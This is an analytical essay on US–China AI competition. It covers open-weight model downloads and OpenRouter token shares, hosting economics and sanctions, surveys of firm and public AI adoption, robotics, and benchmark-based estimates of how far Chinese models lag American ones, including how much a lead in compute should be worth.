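Developers had downloaded Chinese open-weight models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times by March 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Those are about 56 percent and 35 percent of all downloads in the report's data. Chinese models took the lead in the summer of 2025.

Download counts are a poor guide to how much the models are used. Hugging Face counts every request for a model file, so an automated test that fetches the same small model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year. A cloud company that downloads K3 once and serves a million people may add only one download. About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, accounts for over 80 percent of the Chinese total. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but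 find that other measures of use show the same trend.

Model use in scientific papers is one such measure, and bots don't inflate it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that in papers relying on a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use, close to their share of downloads. Qwen alone made up nearly half.

### Is it 13, 30 or 70 percent?

Most writers rely on OpenRouter data for commercial use. An especially popular figure is that Chinese open-weight models had "nearly 30%" of usage in 2025. It comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which studied over 100 trillion tokens of traffic. The Chinese share started as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024, peaked at nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 percent over the year. The study also gives "roughly 30%" as the share of open-weight models from all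 countries in late 2025, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

Both numbers are now far out of date. In the week of 23 November 2026, open-weight models handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Seven Chinese developers accounted for 87 percent of open-weight tokens over the latest eight weeks, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Multiplying the two shares gives Chinese models about 68 percent of all OpenRouter tokens.

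Other figures in circulation differ mostly because they have different denominators:

| Chinese share | Period | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| about 13% | Year to November 2025, average | All tokens on OpenRouter |
| nearly 30% | Highest weeks of 2025 | All tokens on OpenRouter |
| 72.7% | January 2026 | Tokens of the ten most-used open-weight models |
| about 58% | July 2026 | Tokens used by American companies on OpenRouter |
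| 53% | Week to 22 November 2026 | All tokens, counting only Chinese models in the top nine |
| about 68% | Late November 2026 | All tokens on OpenRouter |

The January figure is from Lambert and Brand. The figure for American companies is from 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, which puts it at under 10 percent in early 2025. The 53 percent is from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. It is a minimum because models outside the top nine handled 38 percent of that week's tokens, and some of those models are also Chinese.

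None of these figures shows how many tokens came from American chips. DeepSeek's own servers handle some of the OpenRouter traffic for its models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models, which suggests that other companies do most of the hosting, at least when measured by spending.

### How much of the market OpenRouter covers

OpenRouter handles only a few percent of the world market by value. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that its annualised revenue was $140 million in July 2026. If that is a 5 percent cut of customer spending, the spending was about $2.8 billion a year. OpenRouter's own figures give a lower total. It processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, and customers paid an average of $0.14 per million for the tokens that weren't free. That comes to at most $35 million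 a week, or $1.8 billion a year. Either amount is 2 to 3 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

Its share is larger when measured in tokens, but still small. Its 250 trillion tokens a week come to about 36 trillion a day, a fifth of what ByteDance's Doubao models alone were processing in June.

OpenRouter's marketplace is also unrepresentative. According to Yicai Global, its figures omit developers' own paid services, cloud platforms, apps, and models that companies run on their own servers. Marketplaces attract programmers looking for the cheapest model, and a bank with a contract for Claude has no reason to use one. The figures therefore probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, though they also miss companies that download Qwen and run it privately.

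*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) states that Chinese open models account for the majority of global AI workloads, but no survey of the world market supports this. The statement seems to rest on a claimed market share of 60 percent, which is close to the Chinese share on OpenRouter that summer and may have come from there.

The marketplace data show how little compute serving open models widely can take. Open-weight models from all countries receive slightly more than a quarter of spending on OpenRouter, or roughly $9 million a week. If hosts spent all of it on chips at $2 an hour, they could rent about 27,000, which is well under 1 percent of the world's AI compute. Unless hosts are selling at a loss, that is enough to handle 78 percent of the marketplace's paid and free tokens. One reason so few chips are enough is that by November, 91 percent of the tokens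 that agents sent came from a cache.

### What the United States keeps

American companies earn most of the money from hosting, as the division of $100 shows, but the total is small. If the developer in Nairobi would otherwise have used Claude, a thousand requests to DeepSeek's model bring American companies at most $1.72 instead of $51. They lose that revenue only when the customer would have paid the higher price, and many of the requests that agents now make would not be worth 5 cents each to anyone.

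Hosts also compete hard. Fifty providers offer the October version of V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter at prices from $0.0064 to $0.107 per million tokens, and the cheapest probably make little profit.

Closed American models still earn far more than Chinese ones. Nearly three-quarters of spending on the OpenRouter marketplace goes to closed models, mostly American ones, which are probably underrepresented there. In software development, Claude Opus 5.5 handled 3.5 percent of the tokens in October and November but received 27 percent of the spending. Customers evidently use the cheap models for routine steps and pay for the best model when a mistake would be serious.

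This advantage is shrinking, though. Anthropic's share of spending on programming tasks on OpenRouter fell from 76 percent in January 2026 to 39 percent in November. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek together had 34 percent in November, up from 4 percent a year earlier. Programming is the most valuable of the AI uses on OpenRouter that have good figures, so these shares are better evidence of a Chinese advance than any count of tokens.

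American companies can also release open-weight models. Lambert and Brand compared each large model's downloads with a benchmark for its size, and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times their benchmarks, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its own. Yet little of this shows up in paid use. Meta's Llama models once had a third of open-weight traffic on OpenRouter and now have less than 0.1 percent. GPT-OSS appears in 0.7 percent of the research papers that use one family of models. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight alternative to the Chinese models, in December 2026, too late to be included in any of these counts.

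Some American companies prefer to build on Chinese models. Fortune reports that Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, used Kimi to help build its own agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for simpler tasks. Both got a cheap input from a Chinese developer, which benefits the American economy in a way that is missed if we only look at how American and Chinese models compete.

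### Whether the host can stop serving

The US government could order American companies to stop hosting Chinese models. It came close to threatening this on 21 July 2026, when Treasury Secretary Bessent said sanctions and a trade blacklisting would be "on the agenda" for Chinese companies that stole American technology by distillation (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Distillation here means secretly training on the output of American models. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

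Fedasiuk describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict or ban Chinese models on American infrastructure for security reasons. The other, mostly engineers who use the models, warns that this would hurt software development. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Nvidia sells the chips whether companies use Chinese or American models. Fedasiuk would punish developers that obtain American models' output by fraud, but would keep distillation (training one model on another's output) legal.

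Sanctions would probably hurt Moonshot more than DeepSeek. A large host needs an agreement with Moonshot to serve K3, and Moonshot asks for a share of the revenue. Sanctions normally forbid American companies to sign such an agreement or make the payments. DeepSeek's licence requires no agreement, so the US government would have to ban the hosting itself.

Neither measure would recall the weights. Providers in other countries already have copies, and a customer can switch providers in minutes. To stop these providers from running the models on American chips, the United States would have to attach conditions to the chips it exports and check which models run on them. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips that Chinese companies rent for their own use, not chips that other providers use to run Chinese models. The rule led Moonshot to drop a $150 million deal in Indonesia, according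 to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

### Does wide use make Chinese models better?

Whose models American companies run may matter even if those companies earn most of the money. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that wide use of open models leads to better ones through two feedback loops.

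In the digital loop, cheap open models attract developers, who adapt and improve them, and the improvements attract more developers. By March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models. Luong says this openness has helped Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite having less compute. In the physical loop, factories, robots and logistics networks in China use the models and produce data that American companies can't easily get. Chinese developers use that data to train better models for industry. Luong concludes that export controls slow the digital loop but do little to slow the physical one, since running a small model in a factory takes few advanced chips.

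The digital feedback loop is weaker when the model runs abroad. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT and where it fails. But when a developer in Nairobi sends a request to a DeepSeek model hosted by Fireworks, DeepSeek sees neither the request nor the answer. It learns only from what people choose to publish, such as derivatives, bug reports and faster software for running the model, which its American rivals can also read. Revenue is a more direct form of feedback. If Moonshot gets 30 percent of what large hosts earn from K3, it can spend the money on research.

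The physical loop is harder to dismiss because the data stay in Chinese companies. But the loop depends on how widely Chinese factories use AI and whether their data improve the models, and the number of Qwen derivatives isn't evidence of either. The loop also has little to do with American chips, since those factories can run small models on Chinese chips.

### Which part of the claim survives

More compute lets the United States deploy more AI if deployment means running AI services. American companies own most AI chips, and a request to the Chinese model K3 in one of their data centres adds to American deployment. A count by host should credit that request to the United States, and a count by model should credit it to China. The ratio between the two countries is meaningless if it adds both counts to one country's total or compares American hosts with Chinese models.

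The claim fails if deployment means getting a country's own models into use. China's smaller stock of compute limits how much use Moonshot and DeepSeek can serve themselves, and so how much they earn, but it doesn't limit how many people elsewhere use their models. American models lead in the work customers pay most for. They lead because they are better, and compute preserves that lead only to the extent that it keeps them better.

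## How to compare the use of AI in firms, factories and public services

A company that buys a thousand chatbot subscriptions adds to its supplier's revenue even if its staff never log in. A camera that checks parts on a production line may add nothing to anyone's token count, because its model runs inside the camera. To find out how much work AI does in an economy, researchers have to measure adoption directly. They mostly use five measures:

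- the share of people who use AI
- the share of firms that use it
- how often they use it
- how many of their tasks or departments it reaches, often called depth
- its effect on output, profit or employment

The share of firms that use AI gets the most attention, although it shows very little about how much they use it. A bakery that writes its menu with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that runs its call centre with one.

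### What American surveys find

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. Fortune reports that the share had reached a quarter by December 2026.

Surveys of employees give a much higher figure. Gallup found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, though only 16 percent used it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure still, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which 69 percent of the firms used AI.

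These figures can all be right, because most firms are small, while large firms are more likely to use AI. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with five workers each and ten firms with 100 each. If ten of the small firms and five of the large ones use AI, then 15 percent of firms use it, but 38 percent of workers are at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports the same effect in responses to a special set of Census questions from the winter of 2025–26, where 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment.

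Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used a chatbot only for marketing could have answered no in October and yes in December.

The reported rate of AI adoption rose from about 9 percent in mid-2025 to about 18 percent at the end of the year. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that adoption had been growing by 68 percent a year before the survey question changed. At that pace it would have reached about 12 percent by December, so the new question probably accounts for about six of the nine additional percentage points. Some of those six points may still reflect real growth, since workers' own reports of AI use grew fastest in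 the final quarter of 2025.

Most of this use is shallow. Among the firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

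McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies in many countries found that 37 percent saw any effect of AI on operating profit. That share had not grown, even though more firms were using AI.

Firms' expectations about their own use of AI have become more accurate. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21 percent were, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

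### The nearest Chinese figures

Estimates of the share of people in China who use AI differ by a factor of almost six. S&P Global (2026) found that 89 percent of the online adults it surveyed in China used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute put the figure at 15.4 percent of the working-age population in November 2025, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States.

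Part of the difference arises because an online survey excludes people who are offline from the denominator. But Microsoft's estimate also looks too low. It implies about 150 million working-age users in China, while ByteDance's Doubao alone had some 380 million monthly users by mid-2026. Growth in the intervening months and users outside working age could explain some of the gap, though probably not all. Microsoft bases its estimate partly on use of its own products, which is a weak guide to AI use in China, where people mostly use Doubao and DeepSeek.

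Surveys that use the same questions in both countries avoid some of these problems. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects three sets of results, which differ on which country is ahead. The oldest comes from a 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, and The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Companies Lead World in AI Adoption Rate* adds that survey's figures for full implementation.

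| Survey | Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| SAS, 2024 | Organisations that have fully implemented it | 24% | 19% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI for work | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Number of those people | 57.9 million | 150.4 million |

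In the SAS survey, China leads in AI use and the United States leads in full implementation, so the ranking depends on the measure. If the full implementers are also counted as users, 37 percent of American users had fully implemented AI, compared with 23 percent of Chinese users. CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in spreading AI through its economy.

The surveys of Chinese firms alone mostly come from consultancies, which question executives:

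- China Daily (2025) covered a report in which 46 percent of surveyed companies used generative AI at scale. Only 9 percent had achieved significant gains in productivity, revenue and profit from AI.
- Deloitte and HKU's *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) questioned just over 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong. Firms with more than 5,000 employees made up 44 percent of the sample.
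- Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports a survey of 205 executives. Many could not clearly calculate what their AI projects returned.
- Accenture found in November 2026 that 57 percent of firms would put new money into AI, according to Yicai Global's *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* (2026). It had asked 200 executives.

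Samples like these can't be compared directly with the Census Bureau's finding that a quarter of businesses use AI. Suppose 60 percent of firms with over 5,000 employees use AI and 17 percent of all others do. A survey with the same mix of firm sizes as Deloitte and HKU's would find that 36 percent of firms use AI, while a representative survey would find about 17 percent, because so few firms are that large. Even a random sample of 205 firms would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

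The 9 percent figure counts only firms with significant gains, while McKinsey's 37 percent counts firms reporting any effect on profit, so the two are not directly comparable. Judging by the surveys, many firms in both countries have tried AI, but few can show that it has made them much more money.

China's government has also set adoption targets in its "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. The plan covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for intelligent devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. These targets are hard to judge because the plan does not define the penetration rate. China could get most of the way there as people replace their old phones if a phone with an AI assistant counts,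 but reaching 70 percent by 2027 would be a very large change if every factory and government office needs a working agent.

Public services are especially hard to compare. The Census series covers only businesses, and an announcement that a ministry or hospital has installed an AI system doesn't show how much it is used. Counting announcements would also favour whichever government publicises its projects more. A useful comparison would need figures such as the share of medical scans that software reads, or of benefit claims that it processes, along with the time saved and the errors made.

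### The "survey" of 1,181 firms

RAND's *AI Development in the United States and China*, published on 17 August 2026, compares 743 American companies with 438 Chinese ones. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) brought it to a wider audience, but that title is misleading because RAND didn't send the firms any questions. The dataset covers companies that develop AI models or AI-based products and leaves out those that only use AI, so it can't show how many firms have adopted AI.

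RAND's researchers began with 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept for-profit firms with direct evidence of AI development, such as a named model or a technical paper. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026) reports that they told the language model screening the candidates to exclude a firm if the model's reasoning contained a word like "possibly".

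AI search agents, running mostly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked up what each remaining firm makes and for whom. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen firms by hand and dropped the variables on which the agents' answers often differed from their own. On the variables they kept, the answers matched more than 90 percent of the time, according to the Chinese journal 文化纵横.

US and Chinese firms build similar kinds of models. About 19 percent in each country develop foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, and 27 to 28 percent use the transformer, the design behind most chatbots. The firms differ in what they make and which industries they serve. The table adds approximate numbers of firms, calculated from RAND's percentages.

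| Field or product | US share | US firms | Chinese share | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 15% | 111 | 30% | 131 |
| Transport | 15% | 111 | 26% | 114 |
| Energy | 6% | 45 | 12% | 53 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 28% | 208 | 17% | 74 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 15 | 12% | 53 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% | 52 | 14% | 61 |
| Software only | 61% | 453 | 26% | 114 |

The US and China have similar numbers of AI firms in manufacturing, transport, energy and self-driving. China's AI industry is more concentrated on physical work, but humanoid robots are the only field in the table where it has several times as many developers as the US. Most summaries give only the percentages, so readers can easily conclude, wrongly, that China has twice as many companies working on AI for factories.

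The Chinese numbers are also minimums. RAND relied mostly on English-language sources, and much Chinese development takes place inside power companies, banks and telecoms firms that publish little about it. Huxiu counts more than 140 Chinese companies that make humanoid robots, compared with roughly 53 in RAND's data. RAND probably missed some of the others, and some may fall outside its definition because they buy their AI from someone else. A count of firms also gives a start-up the same weight as BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars.

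### AI that runs outside the data centre

Physical uses of AI matter to the argument about compute because many need little of it once the model exists. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 1.5 gigabytes and fits on a phone. To write ten tokens a second, the phone has to read the whole model ten times a second, which is 15 gigabytes a second. That is about a two-hundredth of the rate at which DeepSeek's software could read from an H800 chip's memory. A model that only spots scratches on a metal part can be far smaller.

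Some machines have to respond too quickly to rely on a data centre. A car on a motorway travels about three metres in a tenth of a second, so it has to use its own chips to recognise a pedestrian. A manufacturer may prefer local chips for other reasons, such as keeping a production line running when the internet connection fails.

None of the estimates of national compute include the chips built into machines such as self-driving cars and factory inspection cameras. A country could deploy large numbers of these machines without adding to its total in H100-equivalents. A count of data-centre chips therefore understates how much AI a country can deploy, especially if it specialises in physical uses.

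Robots' models still have to be trained in data centres, and the most ambitious robots need the most training. The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) describes Chinese companies racing to train their robots on real-world data and simulations. Simulation can take a lot of compute. MERICS's *Embodied AI* finds that China's humanoid robot sector depends on Nvidia's chips and software, even as it rapidly shifts the rest of its hardware supply to China. Robots that understand open-ended instructions may also need to send some requests to a large model running elsewhere.

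### Why a robot count says little about AI

Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, nearly nine times the roughly 34,000 installed in American factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The United States leads China in compute by about the same ratio. China accounted for 54 percent of the world's robot installations that year, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap*. CSIS counts 2,027,200 robots in operation in China and 393,700 in the United States, a ratio of about five to one.

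Most industrial robots use little AI. A traditional welding arm, for example, repeats a programmed path without an AI model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) notes that policy debates about advanced robotics often leave them out for this reason. The number of industrial robots in a country also reflects the size of its manufacturing sector and how many cars and electronics it makes.

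Surveying factories directly gives a better idea of how far AI has spread in them. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory US Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. Only 22.8 percent reported any use of AI as of 2021, and adoption was far lower when weighted by intensity of use. The data predate ChatGPT, so they don't show the current level of adoption, but the method would be worth repeating in both countries.

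China's robot count shows that it has many automated factories to which it could add AI. The Foundation for American Innovation expects industrial robots to use much more AI soon, which would make leadership in building and using them more important. It also finds that China is still a secondary player in the robotics industry, where Japanese and European firms are strong.

Humanoids are closer to what people usually mean by AI robots, but there are few of them. The Chinese company Unitree made just over 5,000 in 2025, less than 2 percent of the number of industrial robots China installed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment describes "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world) as a spectrum. Machines such as UBTech's Walker S2 can do a limited range of real tasks, but neither China nor the West has built a fully autonomous one.

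### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason to care more about adoption than invention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry.

Ding argues that the largest gains from a general-purpose technology come later, as ordinary firms across the economy learn to use it, and that this takes decades. His argument differs from a common theory that countries rise by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States gained more in productivity because machine tools and standardised parts spread through many of its industries. A century later, Japan led in important parts of electronics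 but didn't overtake the United States, which was better at spreading computing through its economy.

Ding argues that diffusion is limited mainly by skill. A country needs many competent engineers and close links between universities and industry, so that firms in unglamorous businesses can hire people who know how to apply the technology. A few brilliant laboratories can't make up for a lack of these people. Ding has also argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that outsiders overrate its power as a result.

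Data on cloud computing provide some support for this. CSIS notes that Chinese firms have been relatively slow to adopt it, which makes software harder to install and update across a company. McElheran and colleagues found that American plants using cloud computing and predictive analytics were also more likely to use AI, while plants that only had older computers on site were not. If Chinese factories follow the same pattern, low cloud adoption will hold back AI in many of them, even if they have plenty of robots. The popularity of chatbots in China is weaker evidence against Ding, since using one takes almost no engineering skill.

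Ding's theory supports the last part of the popular claim, that leadership consists of deployment, but weakens the part about compute. If skilled people are the scarce input, extra chips will not get AI into firms that don't know what to do with it. The shallow use in American surveys fits this well, since a lack of compute is rarely what limits a firm that uses AI in two departments for an hour a week.

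### Chan on China's several races

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that China was running several AI races at once, with its policymakers and companies concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. Chan attributed this partly to policy and partly to their lack of compute and capital. In a Brookings podcast in June, Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously but cares more about using it throughout the economy than about building a machine that can do everything. Luong finds the same emphasis in official language, where the Chinese term for "general AI" appears alongside goals such as higher manufacturing productivity.

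Chan's examples of efficiency are mostly ways to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention, in which the model uses only selected parts of the earlier text for each new token. Moonshot built a version of Kimi that stores each parameter in four bits instead of the usual eight. This can nearly double the model's speed because the chip reads half as much data from memory. Chan cites research showing that extremely low precision makes models worse, so there is a limit to how far this method can go.

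These savings don't close the gap by themselves, since American companies can use the same methods. China gains more than the US only where the extra output meets all the demand for a service, because a larger American surplus is then worth little.

The testimony is also more cautious about China's lead in physical AI than many summaries are. The electric carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are still experimenting with humanoid robots on their assembly lines, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. Chan names Waymo and Tesla as the companies widely considered the leaders in self-driving, and says American firms have some of the best robot models. China's advantage is its supply chains for batteries, sensors and motors, which would let it build robots in numbers that American companies may struggle to match.

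Chan also mentions that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A survey would count this as American adoption, as CSIS points out.

### How agents could change the comparison

This suggests that compute limits adoption less than Heim's argument implies. The strongest objection is that surveys describe light use, while an agent working on a long task can use as much compute as 100 to 1,000 people having short chats. Agents may also ease the shortage of skills that Ding describes. A firm without engineers could ask an agent to connect its old databases, write the missing software and train the staff. If that works well, skills would become less scarce, but chips would become scarcer because agents use so much compute.

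China's large population widens the gap in compute per person. Microsoft's figures imply a working-age population of about 977 million in China and 220 million in the United States, or 4.4 times as many people in China. An American lead of six to eight times in total compute is therefore a lead of roughly 27 to 35 times per working-age person. The per-person gap matters little for factory cameras and chat, but it would matter a great deal if most office workers came to rely on agents.

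ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute. At about 25 agents per B200, that could run some 31 million agents around the clock, or one for every 31 or so working-age people. The United States, with six to eight times as much compute, could run 190 to 250 million, or about one per working-age person. These figures assume that every chip runs agents and ignore the weaker memory of many Chinese chips, so the real numbers would be lower, especially in China. Both countries' compute stocks have also grown since ChinaTalk made its estimate.

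The size of this advantage depends on how much useful work there is for the additional agents to do. China could give its 31 million agents to programmers, engineers and researchers, whose work is probably worth more than that of the average user. The American lead would be worth most if agents were also useful in ordinary jobs, and American firms would have to adopt them far more deeply than they have so far.

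## How to test whether compute explains who leads

World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute has about as much as the rival had 1.9 years earlier (ln 10 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.9). If compute alone determined how good a country's models were, a tenfold US advantage would put the best Chinese models nearly two years behind the best American ones. But Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months, and some estimates are much shorter.

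American models earn most of the money in AI because they are better, so it matters why they are better. If the reason is compute, the American stock of chips helps deployment both by running the models and by improving them. Otherwise, the chips help only by running them.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The smallest reported gaps between US and Chinese models are percentages. In Stanford's index, Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent on one leaderboard in March 2026, and models from the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025 (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent.

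Percentages like these are hard to interpret. On a leaderboard such as Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce chess-style ratings. A model rated 1,500 is 2.7 percent ahead of one rated 1,460, and voters should prefer it about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing anything about the models.

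The gap between US and Chinese models is easier to understand as a lag in months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model that has set a new high on it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Even a lag measured in months can mislead when progress speeds up. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It also finds that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were 8 points, but only four months, behind the best closed ones. Gaining 8 points would take about seven months at the usual pace, so the leaders must have been improving almost twice as fast. When that happens, the gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays the same.

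The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on which tests are used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated two lags for Moonshot's Kimi K3 at its release in July 2026. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The blogger distinguishes these backward-looking lags from a forward-looking one, the time China will need to reach today's best American model. Extrapolating the ECI trend, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release to selected partners in April 2026.

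Developers usually publish the results that suit them. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which it had fixed in advance. The scores below compare the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two of the tests were not public, so their answers were unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

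| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Non-public | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | Non-public | 78% | 44% |

These tests differ in difficulty as well as secrecy. The public ones are so easy for both models that the scores can differ only a little. On a hard cybersecurity test that CAISI built from challenges on a university's training platform, the scores were 71 and 32 percent. Whether secrecy or difficulty explains the gap, the tests on which the two countries look almost equal are the least able to distinguish them. DeepSeek also claims less than its choice of benchmarks suggests. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, points out that DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind.

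K3's results were similarly uneven. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding, which covers the visible part of websites. Six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 known flaws in web-browser software, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

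British tests of earlier Chinese models suggest that the gap in cybersecurity had been narrowing. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, notes. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, but is quoting the UK's AI Security Institute.)

Reports from the autumn disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. In October, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the leader, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). In November, newer tests by the same company showed Chinese open-weight models still trailing, perhaps by more than people had thought, according to *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (VnExpress, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall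 behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months.

A fair estimate of the lag between released models is four to nine months. The true lag may be somewhat longer, because American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its partners did.

### What a lead in compute should be worth

The figure of 1.9 years for a tenfold gap assumes that Chinese developers are as far behind in their methods as in their models. That is probably too pessimistic for China, since methods spread through papers, open-weight models and people changing jobs. Egan accepts that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. If Chinese developers get every new method immediately, they have only the difference in compute to make up, and the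 improvement in methods helps them do it. The yearly growth that counts is then 3.3 × 2.8, or about 9.3-fold:

months behind = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

The right compute ratio may also be smaller than the national one, because a laboratory trains its models with its own compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart.

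| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lag if methods are late too | Lag if methods spread at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading laboratory in each country (Parrack) | 13 months | 7 months |
| 6 to 1 | The two countries, low estimate | 18 months | 10 months |
| 8 to 1 | The two countries, high estimate | 21 months | 11 months |
| 10 to 1 | The top five developers in each country (Pilz and Khan) | 23 months | 12 months |

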